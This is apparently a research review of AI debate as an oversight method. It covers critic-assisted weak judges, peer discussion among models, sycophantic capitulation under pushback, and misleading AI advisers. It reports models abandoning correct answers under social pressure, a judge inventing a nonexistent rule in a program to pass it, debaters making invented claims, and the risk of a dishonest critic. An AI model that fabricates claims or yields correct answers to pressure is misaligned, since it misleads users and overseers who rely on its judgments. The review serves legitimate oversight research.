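| Code | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.739 | +0.010 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.690 | +0.049 |
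| Maths | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.746 | −0.004 |
| Maths | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.575 | −0.050 |

The three pairings that did better with debate than with consultancy also did better with debate than with answer-only judging. Their plain accuracy rose too, from about 76% to 92% for Gemini, 63% to 81% for Claude and 78% to 88% for the larger Qwen pair on code. For Claude, answer-only judging had barely beaten accepting every solution, so nearly all of the judge's gain over accepting every solution came from the debate.

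Whether debate appears to help on maths depends on the baseline. The team counts the gpt-oss pair as a success because debate beat consultancy by more than six points. But consultancy had made that judge less accurate than it was with the solution alone, and debate only brought it back to the same level. The smallest Qwen judge scored 0.625 both with the solution alone and after the critic's first message, but its score dropped five points once it read the later speeches.

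Debate corrected different mistakes in different judges. On code, Qwen3.5-35B accepted about 65% of wrong solutions when it saw no arguments and about 33% after a debate, the reverse of what happened with GPT-5-nano. Opus 4.5 instead tended to reject correct solutions when judging alone. It did so on 21% of all puzzles, and debate reduced this to less than 1%. Debate also made it accept slightly more wrong solutions, so it gained because the critic's agreement persuaded it to trust correct ones.

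One reader objected that macro-F1 can reward a judge for splitting its verdicts more evenly, even if it is guessing. The researchers replied that this could explain only about one point of the 14-point lead over consultancy for the larger Qwen pair on code, and that accuracy also rose by 7.6 points. The same reader said that a critic who is free to agree is closer to a "scaffolded grader" than to adversarial debate. The study shows that a second opinion from a strong model can help a judge, but because the critic was free to agree, it does not test what happens when a debater must defend an answer it believes is wrong.

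### Two conditions for a useful critic

Critics helped in three of the five original pairings, where they classified solutions clearly better than the judge did from the solution alone. In the other two, the gpt-oss critic was slightly worse than its judge, and the critic for the smallest Qwen judge was better by less than one point. The team had first considered whether critics helped because models are better at checking solutions than at writing them, but this was true of the stronger model in all five pairings, so it does not explain why only three benefited.

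The other condition was that the judge checked the critic's claims instead of just summarising them. An AI reviewer read a sample of transcripts in which the judge had reached the correct verdict, and recorded how often the judge had done its own checking. In the three successful pairings, the judge did so in at least 78% of the sampled transcripts in every format. When a critic was present, the gpt-oss judge seems to have relied on it instead of checking for itself. It checked in 82% of the sampled consultancies but only 31% of debates. Without the later speeches, it checked in 67% of cases when it saw only the solution and 16% when it also saw the critic's opening message.

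*When does debate help a weak judge?* gives an example in which debate helped. A program had to build a tree, a branching network of points, whose branch sizes added up to a requested total. The smallest possible total for three points is five, but the program accepted a request for a total of three. When the judge saw only the solution, it tried the task's examples and one trivial case, and passed the program. In the debate, the critic explained the minimum. The judge worked out the minimum again, tested a request for three points and a total of three, and correctly failed the program.

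In another task, a program printed 4 for an input of zero when the correct output was 1. The gpt-oss critic pointed out that zero was a problem. The judge didn't check the program properly and claimed, in a table, that it had a special rule for zero and printed 1. No such rule existed, but the judge dismissed the objection and passed the program.

The evidence for the first condition is stronger. For the larger Qwen pair on code, the team replaced the judge with one as large as the critic. The new judge scored 0.801 from the solution alone, up from 0.661, but its score after debate, 0.837, was almost the same as the smaller judge's. The gain from debate shrank from 17 points to less than four, as one would expect if the critic's advantage over the judge mattered. The original prompt had also made the smaller judge too suspicious of correct solutions. A simpler prompt raised that judge's score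 from the solution alone to 0.746, which cut the gain to about ten points.

It is less clear that checking matters separately. Both conditions held in all three successful pairings and failed in both unsuccessful ones, so the study can't show what would happen if a judge met only one of them. There were also only five pairings, so a measure unrelated to debate would rank the three successful ones above the other two one time in ten by chance.

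Later results cast further doubt on whether the successful judges were checking independently. In the June version, recall (here, how well the judge classified solutions as correct or incorrect) was 0.875 for the larger Qwen judge when the critic was right and 0.466 when it was wrong. For the gpt-oss judge, which supposedly did less checking, it fell from 0.903 to 0.564. The critic's mistakes probably came on harder problems, so even a judge that checked everything would likely have done somewhat worse on them. But the researchers concluded that judges were "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, despite instructions to verify the solution.

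In the three original pairings where debate helped, the judge's macro-F1 was also within three points of the critic's own. A developer could have got nearly the same result by asking the critic alone for a verdict. That works as long as the critic is honest, but it gives little protection against a dishonest one, and that protection is the main reason to have a separate judge.

### Why the two studies disagree

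The studies differ in several ways. In the two-proposer debates, judges assessed each debater on its own solution. The researchers later realised that this gave debaters no incentive to engage with each other. In the second study, the critic judged the proposer's solution and had none of its own to defend.

The format can't be the whole explanation, because the first study also tested a proposer with a critic. On code, with the GPT-5 models, that version was less accurate than answer-only judging. The strength of the models may matter too. Qwen3-4B was a judge in both studies, and debate did not make it clearly better at judging code in either, even though the second used a stronger debater. The judges that became more accurate with debate were all larger or newer.

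The second study also replaced the faulty programming benchmark, and its debaters made more mistakes on code than GPT-5-mini had, as they could solve only 65% to 74% of their programming tasks. In the first study, both of GPT-5-mini's programs were correct in 82% of rounds, so a judge that accepted everything would have done well, and a critic had few errors to expose. A shortage of errors can't explain that study's results on grid puzzles, though, because both solutions were correct in only 44% of those rounds. No experiment changed these features one at a time, so their separate effects are unknown.

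Arcadia Alignment, a separate research group, also found benefits from adding a critic. It had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write many solutions to each task, picked the ones that a weaker judge rated highest, and measured how often they were correct. On programming tasks with no critic, the judge's favourite was less likely to be correct when there were more solutions to choose from, because the judge increasingly rewarded convincing mistakes. A critic reduced this problem. The main experiments covered only 28 questions and measured the quality of the chosen solution, not the judge's accuracy, but they suggest that a critic can help even a judge that gives its verdict without reasoning first.

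## Models that give up correct answers in discussion with peers

In a peer discussion, several models answer a question, read one another's answers and reasoning, and answer again. Researchers usually call this multi-agent debate, but nobody assigns the models a side and there is no separate judge. Each model argues for its own answer and also decides whether to keep it.

The first-round answers show how well the models do without help. The group's final answer is usually a majority vote, so it can be compared with a majority vote taken before the discussion to see what the discussion changed. It can also be compared with the strongest member's answers alone to see whether the group improved on that model. Groups have often been less accurate than both.

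### Votes before and after discussion

Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025), in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, tested groups of three models on everyday knowledge (CommonSenseQA), academic subjects (MMLU) and school maths (GSM8K). They used every possible mix of GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, all models from 2023 and 2024. Each model answered alone, then had two rounds in which it could revise its response after seeing the others' latest ones. The table shows the accuracy of the majority vote before and after these two rounds, averaged over five samples of 100 questions.

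| Group | CommonSenseQA | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 GPT | 75.6 → 74.8 | 81.4 → 82.2 | 94.0 → 94.4 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Llama | 74.8 → 74.0 | 82.6 → 81.0 | 93.6 → 94.6 |
| 2 GPT, 1 Mistral | 74.6 → 72.4 | 82.8 → 80.8 | 93.4 → 93.0 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Llama | 66.2 → 64.4 | 65.0 → 68.0 | 88.4 → 92.8 |
| 1 of each | 66.6 → 65.4 | 57.8 → 63.4 | 86.8 → 90.2 |
| 1 GPT, 2 Mistral | 62.4 → 59.4 | 65.8 → 58.8 | 90.2 → 87.8 |
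| 3 Llama | 63.0 → 58.6 | 61.6 → 57.8 | 87.6 → 84.2 |
| 2 Llama, 1 Mistral | 58.2 → 50.2 | 51.8 → 43.6 | 82.6 → 75.8 |
| 1 Llama, 2 Mistral | 53.4 → 46.8 | 40.0 → 28.0 | 61.0 → 64.8 |
| 3 Mistral | 44.4 → 39.4 | 33.6 → 24.4 | 43.6 → 46.4 |

Discussion made the vote less accurate in 21 of the 30 cases, including all ten on CommonSenseQA. Many of the individual changes are small enough to be due to chance, but chance is a less likely explanation for a drop in all ten CommonSenseQA cases.

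A group could lose accuracy even when it started with a low score. On MMLU, three copies of Mistral fell from 33.6% to 24.4%, about what random guessing among four options would score. The group must have lost at least 27% of its correct votes, and its loss rate must have been more than twice its correction rate. The people in Carro and colleagues' debates also started with low scores, but they gained accuracy because the debaters had knowledge they lacked, whereas Mistral's peers had no knowledge beyond its own.

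Wynn and colleagues found that most models that started with a wrong answer did not correct it, and that among models that changed their answers, more went from right to wrong than from wrong to right. Models that kept a correct answer through the first exchange were also less able to keep it when peers disagreed in the second.

### Groups that did worse than their best member

GPT-4o-mini alone scored 74.8% on CommonSenseQA, 82.6% on MMLU and 93.2% on GSM8K. Only two of the table's 18 results for groups that included it beat GPT-4o-mini alone, both on maths and by less than 1.5 points. With two Mistral partners on MMLU, the group finished 24 points below GPT-4o-mini alone. It lost about 17 of those points in the first vote, because the two weaker models could outvote the stronger one, and the other seven in the discussion that followed.

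In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) ran a larger test in which small open models judged other models' solutions. Each judge saw a question, the reference answer and a solution, and marked the solution correct or incorrect. In the discussions, three judges gave their verdicts, then criticised and revised them for up to five rounds. If they still disagreed, the majority decided.

None of the seven groups in the main comparison matched its strongest member working alone. The best group, three copies of Qwen3-4B, scored 87.04%, while one copy alone scored 87.81%. The other six groups scored between 0.69 and 3.29 points below their strongest members. Each group gave nearly 65,000 verdicts, so even the smallest gap is unlikely to be due to chance.

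Five of the seven groups consisted of three copies of one model, so a weaker partner can't explain their results. However, the copies ran with different amounts of randomness, and the more random ones may have made more mistakes from the start. The two mixed groups each scored about one point above their members' average, which is better than picking a member at random but worse than picking the best.

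Laddha and colleagues suggest that a one-word verdict gives models little to discuss, so a model that was right can adopt a peer's confident mistake. The judges could also see the reference answer, so a peer had little to add.

### Early agreement is a sign of an easy question

Longer discussions tend to end with worse answers. In *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Pitre, Hou and colleagues (2026) gave 7,300 tasks to groups of models, mostly groups of three, five or seven. The tasks included medical exams, finance, ethics and programming. Most discussions stopped when all the models agreed, or after five rounds. Runs that ended after one round were right 82.1% of the time, compared with 46.4% for longer runs.

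This doesn't show that the extra rounds caused the errors. Models tend to agree immediately on easy questions, so the longer discussions are left with the hard ones. A similar gap would appear even if discussion had no effect. Suppose three models answer 500 easy questions, which each model gets right 90% of the time, and 500 hard two-option questions, on which each model guesses. If they all agree, they stop after one round. Otherwise they talk without changing their answers, then vote. The one-round runs would be right 87% of the time and the longer runs 61%.

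Pitre and colleagues acknowledge that immediate agreement often means the question was easier, and that longer discussions can still be useful. Runs that lasted more than one round produced 61% of the correct final answers.

Comparing the first majority answer with the final answer on the same questions better shows what happened during the discussions. The next table uses the team's counts of majorities that changed from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

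| Question set | First majority right | Final answer right | Loss rate (l) | Correction rate (c) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance (FinQA) | 36.8% | 47.7% | 5% | 20% |
| Multi-step facts (HotpotQA) | 41.3% | 61.3% | 12% | 42% |
| Multi-step facts (MuSiQue) | 21.1% | 35.6% | 8% | 21% |
| Academic subjects (MMLU) | 54.3% | 66.0% | 3% | 29% |
| Medical exams (MedQA) | 7.2% | 63.0% | 5% | 61% |
| Ethics | 70.5% | 61.5% | 17% | 11% |
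| All | 38.7% | 55.8% | 9% | 34% |

Accuracy rose by 17 points overall, although the longer runs had looked poor. It fell only on the ethics set, where the groups' starting accuracy was highest.

The gains probably overstate the value of discussion. Ordinary mistakes can't explain a first majority that is right only 7.2% of the time on a multiple-choice medical exam. In nearly half of the discussions, at least one model failed to give a usable answer at some point, and the counts probably treat many of these blanks as wrong, though filling in a blank is easier than correcting a mistake. Some groups also had search tools or a supervising model. In comparisons on the same questions, access to retrieved evidence cut the failure rate on the two multi-step sets from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three models to seven made no significant difference.

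### Why models side with the majority

In experiments by Wynn and colleagues, a model was most likely to abandon a correct answer when neither of its peers shared it. The team sees this as evidence of social influence.

Following the majority can be sensible, though. GPT-4o-mini answers 82.6% of MMLU questions correctly. If two other copies of it both choose the same different answer, that answer is about 14 times as likely to be correct as its own. But if the two peers are copies of Mistral, which is right 34% of the time, GPT-4o-mini's own answer is about six times as likely to be correct as theirs. Both figures assume that the models make independent mistakes, spread evenly over the wrong options. If the models tend to make the same mistakes, the first figure is too high, because the second peer may be repeating the first one's mistake. The prompt called the peers "other agents" and did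 not say how accurate they were, so GPT-4o-mini had to infer this from their reasoning.

Question difficulty may also explain part of the pattern. A correct answer that no peer shares is more likely to be a lucky guess on a hard question, and a model might give up such an answer easily in any setting.

Larger groups were less likely to adopt a correct minority answer. In discussions that Pitre and colleagues classified as having one, the final answer was right in about 41% of cases with three models, 22% with five and 12% with seven. A simple vote would also have rejected these minority answers, so the failures are missed chances to improve on voting rather than losses caused by discussion. Agreement also raised the models' stated confidence, by 10.5 points in runs that ended with a wrong answer and by 5.5 points in runs that ended with a correct one.

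Wynn and colleagues tried to reduce conformity with an idea from political science, where paying people for correct answers to factual questions makes their answers less partisan. They told the models that each correct answer would earn a fixed payoff and that the goal was to maximise the total. The models did not give up significantly fewer correct answers, and in many cases they gave up more. A payoff that exists only in the prompt is a weak incentive, but the models may also have already been aiming for correct answers and misjudged their peers' wrong answers as correct.

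### When discussion does help

Chen, Niu and colleagues (2025), in *When and Why Does Multi-Agent Debate Fail and Does It Really Underperform?*, argue that debate fails because of what the models are asked to do. They say that models mislead the judge when they have to win and drop useful objections when they have to agree. In their alternative, collaborative debate, each of two models supplies evidence the other has missed, concedes points the other gets right, backs its claims with quotations, and points out possible weaknesses in its own case. The models skip the debate if their first answers agree.

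The team tested how well the three approaches found mistakes in GPT-4's responses. The first model in each pair also acted as the judge. Scores are F2, averaged over ten runs. F2 is a version of F1 that gives more weight to finding real mistakes than to avoiding false alarms.

| First model and judge | Partner | Stronger model alone | Collaborative | Seeking consensus | Competitive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
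| GPT-4o-mini | Llama-3.1-70B | 81.0 | 83.5 | 82.1 | 62.1 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | GPT-4o-mini | 81.0 | 83.1 | 82.4 | 71.0 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Mistral-Small | 81.0 | 79.4 | 76.9 | 42.9 |
| Llama-3.1-70B | Mistral-Small | 77.3 | 79.8 | 77.2 | 60.8 |

With partners of similar ability, collaborative debate beat the stronger model alone by 2.6 and 2.1 points. Chen and colleagues conclude that discussion works best between comparable models that make different mistakes. A perfect judge that always sided with whichever model was right would have reduced errors by 18% to 77%, depending on the pair and the task, so the debates achieved only part of the possible improvement.

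The results with Mistral-Small, which scored only 62.4 alone, make the condition about similar ability less clear. GPT-4o-mini scored lower when paired with Mistral-Small than it did alone, which fits the team's explanation, but Llama gained 2.5 points with the same partner.

F2 also makes the gains look larger than another measure might. If 60% of the responses contained a mistake, a checker that flagged every response would score 88 on F2. In a separate single run, the two comparable pairs gained about four points on F2 but only about 1.4 on F1, so some of the improvement came from flagging more responses. The evidence from other tasks is limited. Collaborative debate brought no gain on school maths, where a single model already scored about 90%, and on a 30-problem competition paper at best it solved two more problems than the best single model.

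Even so, changing the instructions made a large difference. Competitive debate with assigned sides scored between 10 and 38 points below the stronger model alone. Chen and colleagues show mathematically that in the worst case, competing debaters tell the judge nothing useful, but an ideal judge would then ignore them and do as well as without them. The real judges must have been misled, and transcripts of the competitive debates contained many invented or overconfident claims.

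### What applies to a judge who only listens

Having one ally seems to protect a correct answer, both when models discuss a question with peers and when people judge a debate. Models gave up fewer correct answers when a peer agreed with them, and people judging COVID-19 claims kept far more of their correct answers when a second debater defended those answers than when a single consultant argued against them. The peer discussions also support the explanation that help works by giving the judge knowledge it lacks. Groups of equally weak models often got worse, and access to evidence mattered more than extra members.

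Majority pressure does not arise in an ordinary debate, because each side has only one speaker. In peer discussion, it can build up over several rounds, because each model that switches to the wrong answer adds to the pressure on the others. When a judge only listens, the judge's errors do not make the debaters less accurate.

When nobody assigns the sides, a peer's disagreement is also some evidence that the first answer is wrong, because the peer has usually reached a different answer by itself. An assigned opponent would disagree either way, so a judge should give weight to its arguments but not to its disagreement. The rates at which models defer to their peers are therefore a poor guide to how often they would defer to a consultant with an assigned answer. They may be more relevant to panels of judges that discuss a case before voting, since each member hears what the others actually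 believe.

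## What moves a judge off a correct answer

When a consultant argues against a judge's correct answer, the judge has to decide again, learns that someone disagrees, reads extra text, and sees reasons for another answer, often in confident language. Any of these could make the judge switch, and most experiments on debate and consultancy vary all of them together.

### The possible causes

Suppose a judge has correctly answered that sound travels faster in water than in air, and a consultant has to argue for air. The consultant might say that air is thinner, so the sound meets less resistance. This is wrong because water is much harder to compress than air, which matters more than its greater density. A judge who doesn't know that may find the argument convincing.

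The consultant could also persuade the judge through style, for example by calling the point indisputable or adding technical terms that contribute nothing. A long case could help too, if the judge takes length as a sign of strength.

A judge can also abandon a correct answer without reading any argument against it. Irrelevant text, such as a page about whale song, might distract the judge from the question without favouring either answer. The judge might also switch just because it has to answer twice, or because someone says it is wrong.

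### Five conditions that would separate the causes

An experimenter could record a judge's first answers, then have the judge answer again under one of five conditions. The judge would see no added text, neutral text as long as an argument, a bare statement that another answer is correct, an argument for that answer, or arguments for both answers. Each cause of switching away from a correct answer would produce a different pattern of switches across these conditions.

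| Main cause | Asked again | Neutral text | Bare contradiction | One-sided argument | Both sides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Being asked again | High | Same | Same | Same | Same |
| Being contradicted | Low | Low | High | No higher than after contradiction | Lower, since one side agrees with the judge |
| Distraction | Low | High | Low | High | High |
| Length | Low | Low | Low | High if long, even if padded | Low if both cases are equally long |
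| Style | Low | Low | High if confident | High only if confident or technical | Low if both sides use the same style |
| False argument | Low | Low | Low | High even if short and plain | Lower if the other side answers it |

Several causes probably act together, and comparing conditions would show how much each adds. If a judge lost 5% of its correct answers when asked again, 6% after neutral text, 20% after a contradiction and 30% after an argument, then contradiction would account for about 15 points and the argument for another 10. To separate the effect of the argument's content from that of its length and style, the experimenter would need to test short and plain, padded, and confidently worded versions.

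Questions with more than two options also help separate the effect of a false argument from distraction. A false argument should move most of the judge's lost correct answers to the option it supports, whereas distraction should spread them across the other options. This difference can't be seen with two options, because every switch from the correct answer goes to the same wrong one. *Beyond Sycophancy* (2026), which tests models on moral questions, defines a transfer ratio that compares the probability gained by the answer an argument supports with the probability lost by the original answer. A ratio near 1 means that the model adopted the new answer, while a ratio near 0 means that it lost confidence in the old one without adopting the new one.

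### Contradiction without an argument

Disagreement alone can move a judge off a correct answer. In Tang and Lin's experiment, Claude Sonnet 4 lost almost four times as many correct answers when another assistant disagreed as when it was only asked to reconsider. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, made a similar comparison with 11 commercial models. They showed each model a question and its earlier answer, then asked it to answer again. In some runs, they added only one line, in which the user disagreed.

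In a test of six models on arithmetic problems, Claude Haiku 4.5 changed its answer about 70 percentage points more often when the user stated the opposite answer than when the user only asked again. It also gave up correct answers more readily than wrong ones. When it replied to the user's opposite answer without showing any calculation, it switched 98% of the time.

Claude Sonnet 4.6 often responded by checking its work. It wrote out calculations in 15% of replies when asked again, but in 70% to 91% under four of the six polite forms of pushback. At least 84% of those replies with calculations ended with the correct answer. Contradicting a judge can therefore improve its accuracy if the judge responds by working through the problem again.

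Opposing opinions changed even some answers that a model had given consistently. Huang and Zhang first had each model answer moral questions 21 times each, without scoring the answers as right or wrong. An opposing opinion then raised Claude Sonnet 5's rate of switching by 17.5 points where it had given the same answer every time, and by 91.7 points where its answers had been more evenly split. If factual questions work the same way, a contradicted judge would mostly abandon lucky guesses and hunches, but also some correct answers that it reliably gives alone.

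How often a model switches its answer also depends on how the user words the contradiction. On the moral questions, GPT-5 mini switched 38.1 points more often when the user gave an opposing opinion, but only 4.7 points more often when the user mildly challenged its answer without offering a different one. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the increases were 13.1 and 21.7 points. An experiment that used only one wording could therefore rank the models in the wrong order.

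*Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) distinguishes unsupported yielding, in which a model drops a correct answer without receiving new information, from rational updating, in which it corrects a wrong answer after seeing relevant evidence. Small models seem especially prone to unsupported yielding. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) tested a Qwen and a Llama model with simple doubt, claims of authority, emotional appeals and social pressure. The models replaced 41.8% and 43.1% of their correct answers with wrong ones, and corrected only 12.5% and 14.0% of their wrong answers. At these rates, pushback lowers accuracy if it starts above about 23% for one model and 25% for the other, as it would for almost any model worth using as a judge.

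Larger models do better, but they may still lose accuracy overall. *A Capitulation Direction Emerges With Scale and Is Causally Load-Bearing* (2026) reports that the loss rate fell relative to the correction rate as models grew, and that the two were about equal in models with seven to eight billion parameters. Equal rates give a break-even accuracy of 50%, so a model that starts out right more than half the time would end up less accurate.

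The same paper separately counts cases in which a model stops defending its answer but doesn't choose another. In one small Qwen model, simple pushback looked more harmful than emotional pushback when only switches to a wrong answer counted. Emotional pushback looked more harmful when abandoned answers counted too, but that difference wasn't statistically significant. A judge who must choose between two answers can't abandon one without choosing the other, so a forced choice may turn doubt into an error.

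### Text without an argument

Neutral text seems to do little damage by itself. *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* (2026) tested GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model on questions about images over four rounds of conversation. Accuracy stayed close to 100% when a neutral paragraph was added in every round. A single persuasive paragraph of about the same length caused a much larger drop in the first round, so distraction and the amount of text don't explain the losses for these two models. But the models could still see the image, and a judge relying on memory might be easier to distract.

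Padding may have more effect when it accompanies an argument. In *Reasoning or Rambling?* (2025), a small model persuaded another 65.8% of the time when its message included its reasoning. Replacing the reasoning with meaningless padding of the same length lowered the rate only to 62.3%, and replacing it with repetitions of the persuader's conclusion raised the rate to 70.9%.

These results are compatible if length and repetition make an argument look stronger but have no effect when there is no argument. The neutral-text condition would then miss part of the effect of length. To measure the full effect, an experimenter would also have to pad a short argument and check whether the judge gave up more correct answers.

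### A one-sided argument

*Who Flips?* (Nikeghbal, Kargaran et al., 2026) used 2,052 multiple-choice questions from MMLU to measure how often seven models gave up a correct answer after reading an argument for a wrong one. For each wrong option, a model wrote arguments of one, three, five and ten sentences. The same model then answered the question in a fresh session and, if it was right, read one of the arguments and answered again.

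Qwen3.5-35B lost 17.5% of its correct answers, GPT-5.1 lost 23.4%, and Llama-3.1-8B lost 97.3%. Argument length made little difference on average. The mean loss rate was 48.4% with one-sentence arguments and 50.2% with ten-sentence arguments. Two smaller Qwen models lost about ten percentage points more with the longest arguments. The three most stable models lost slightly less, but that difference could be due to chance.

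The team wanted to test arguments without social pressure, so it left out phrases such as "I think you're wrong". But it still told the model in the prompt that the reasoning supported another choice. The team didn't test a bare contradiction or a plain request to answer again, so the results can't show how many of the losses came from the argument. Llama-3.1-8B switched away from 97.1% of its correct answers after a single sentence, which suggests that little argument was needed to change them.

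Telling a model that it had written the argument in an earlier session raised the loss rate by 7.1 points on average, even though the argument was identical. Models therefore responded to the supposed source as well as to the reasons. Nikeghbal and colleagues also found that the arguments models resisted used more confident language than the ones they accepted, which is evidence against style being the main cause in this experiment.

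Other results suggest that the argument itself matters. Models gave up 20.9% of correct answers on elementary maths and 80.8% on moral disputes, perhaps because it is harder to write a plausible case for a wrong sum. When the team chose the most effective argument for each question from all seven models, the average share of correct answers given up rose from 50.2% to 61.5%. Part of this rise was automatic, because the team picked the arguments that had already changed the most answers from the same models. Overall, the model being challenged explained 76.7% of the variation in this share, compared with 12.0% for the model that wrote the argument.

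Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, come closer to separating the effect of an argument from the effect of being contradicted. They collected answers from eight models to five sets of multiple-choice questions and found pairs that disagreed. They challenged each model with another model's full reasoning, part of that reasoning or only its answer. They also tried casual challenges, such as asking whether the model was sure and naming the other answer.

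Models were more persuaded by a challenge that included full reasoning than by one that gave only an answer, even when the reasoning was wrong. But casual challenges with little or no justification swayed them more than formal critiques did. Models were also more likely to accept a competing answer when it came as a user's reply than when they compared the two answers side by side.

In both settings, the model could see its original answer and the challenge to it. The settings differed in whether someone contradicted the model or asked it to judge between two answers. This suggests that debates may protect correct answers partly because the judge isn't asked to defend one. A test of this should address the judge in the same way in the one-sided and two-sided conditions. Otherwise, an effect of the framing could be mistaken for an effect of the second argument.

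### People with an adviser who misleads them

The closest comparable experiment with people is in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025). In it, 888 people took a ten-question quiz on trivia, common illusions and forecasts, with two options per question. Some worked alone, while others chatted with an adviser, either a human or Claude 3.5 Sonnet. On each question, the experimenters randomly assigned the adviser to argue for the correct or the wrong answer. Quiz takers and human advisers could earn money by succeeding.

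| Adviser | Arguing for the correct answer | Arguing for the wrong answer | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 70.2% |
| Human | 78.0% | 62.4% | 70.2% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.4% | 55.1% | 68.8% |

Misleading advice from Claude lowered people's accuracy by 15.1 points, so they lost at least a fifth of the correct answers they would have given alone. Truthful advice raised accuracy by almost as much, so advice that was right half the time made little difference overall. At these rates, Claude would improve people's accuracy if it argued for the correct answer on more than about 55% of questions.

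A follow-up with DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions found a larger imbalance between the harm from misleading advice and the benefit from truthful advice. People scored 75.3% alone, 83.6% with truthful advice and 57.8% with misleading advice. Their higher starting accuracy may explain the imbalance.

Message length can't explain all of the drop in accuracy. Human advisers wrote about 14 words per question and Claude about 70, yet the humans still caused roughly half as large a drop when they misled people. When the researchers tested whether length explained Claude's advantage, word count seemed to matter on its own, but its effect was no longer significant once they accounted for other features of the text.

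The best-supported explanation for why Claude was more persuasive than humans was its greater use of words such as "completely" and "totally", but this accounted for only about 1.4 of the nearly eight points between them. The experimenters also didn't vary the wording, so these words may have accompanied some other persuasive feature. DeepSeek used them more than Claude did but was less persuasive.

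People also became better at resisting misleading advice. Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points with each question, while its success in arguing for correct ones didn't fall significantly. The people who judged COVID-19 claims also faced several consultants each, so they may have learned the same caution.

Once an AI has persuaded someone of a wrong answer, further research may not correct the error. Recchia and colleagues had 106 freelancers answer questions about law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. Participants gave an initial probability, read GPT-4's answer and then researched it online for about 20 minutes. They knew that the model was usually but not always right. Their confidence in its answer kept rising during the research even when the answer was wrong, though by less than when it was right. Some said they had found nothing that contradicted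 the AI. This is confirmation bias, the tendency to favour evidence for what one already believes, and it could make a loss of accuracy permanent, whatever first caused it.

### Style and length when both sides speak

Agarwal and Khanna (2025), in *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, tested five small open models on TruthfulQA. One copy of a model explained the correct answer in a neutral tone. Another defended a false answer forcefully and emotionally, and a third judged between them. Neither debater could reply to the other. The word limit for both sides varied from 30 to 300.

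Their main measure gives more weight to errors that the judge made confidently. For each question, they multiplied the judge's stated confidence, as a fraction of five, by the probability the model assigned to its preferred answer. Calling this combined confidence w, the confidence-weighted override rate is

(sum of w where the judge chose the falsehood) / (sum of w over all questions).

In one of their examples, a judge chose the falsehood with a stated confidence of 4 out of 5 and a probability of 0.92, so its combined confidence, w, was 0.8 × 0.92 = 0.736. Suppose the same judge answered three other questions correctly, with combined confidences of 0.95, 0.48 and 0.24. It would have chosen the falsehood on 25% of the four questions, but its rate weighted by w would be 0.736/2.406, or about 31%. If the 0.736 and 0.24 were swapped, making the judge less confident in its wrong answer, the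 weighted rate would be only 10%.

For most of the models, this rate was lowest when answers were 90 to 120 words long. With longer answers, it rose again for Mistral 7B and, more mildly, for the Llama and Granite models, but stayed fairly low for Phi-4 14B. Very short answers may have left out facts the judge needed, while long ones gave the persuasive debater more room for rhetoric. The dip is hard to interpret, though, because the weighted rate can fall when a judge makes the same number of errors with less confidence.

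Agarwal and Khanna did not measure how accurate the judges were unassisted, so their results don't show how many correct answers the judges abandoned. On TruthfulQA, a judge might well have believed the falsehood before reading anything. The false side always argued more forcefully, so the design can't isolate the effect of style. It also can't test whether the longer argument wins, because both sides had the same length limit.

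In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) avoided the problem with style by varying which side used a persuasion tactic. They recruited 369 people to judge one AI debate each about a detective story, with one debater accusing the culprit and the other an innocent suspect. In most debates, one side used anchoring (relying on the influence of information the judge saw early), logical fallacies, unnecessary jargon or a longer case.

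On average, the manipulations shifted verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). People chose the first speaker's suspect 67% of the time when that speaker used a manipulation and 50% when the opponent did. The average shift is half the difference between these two rates.

| Manipulation | Shift towards the manipulated side | 95% confidence interval |
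|---|---|---|
| Longer case | 11.1 points | −0.8 to 22.3 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 points | −2.4 to 20.4 |
| Jargon | 7.2 points | −3.9 to 17.8 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 points | −3.9 to 18.0 |

No single manipulation had a significant effect, and the experiment was too small to show whether one worked better than another. The longer case also included an extra supporting reason, so even a clear result would not have shown the effect of length alone. The team kept only manipulated debates that moved at least one of six AI judges in the intended direction and no judge in the opposite direction. Less carefully chosen rhetoric might therefore have less effect on people.

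The judges hadn't read the story. They learned about the case from the debaters, so they had no answer of their own to give up. They were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first and 41% when it spoke second, so overall they did little better than chance. Speaking order may not explain the gap, because each of the four stories had a fixed order and some may have been harder. The experiment shows that rhetoric can sway an undecided judge even when an opponent can reply. A judge who already knew the answer might be less affected.

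People who correctly identified the manipulated side chose it less often than others did (48% against 63%). Noticing the rhetoric may have protected them, but they answered questions about it only after giving their verdict, so they may have been quicker to call a side biased if they had already rejected it. People who cited physical evidence for their verdict were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for people who gave other explanations.

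### Which conditions researchers have run

| Experiment | Judges | Conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Tang and Lin | Models | Asked again, contradiction |
| Huang and Zhang | Models | Asked again, contradiction |
| *Do Images Speak Louder than Words?* | Models | Neutral text, one-sided argument |
| Nikeghbal and colleagues | Models | One-sided argument |
| Kim and Khashabi | Models | Contradiction, one-sided argument, both sides |
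| Liu, Salvi and colleagues | People | One-sided argument, with a separate group answering alone |
| Rahman and colleagues, Carro and colleagues | People and models | One-sided argument, both sides |
| Agarwal and Khanna | Models | Both sides |
| Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues | People | Both sides |

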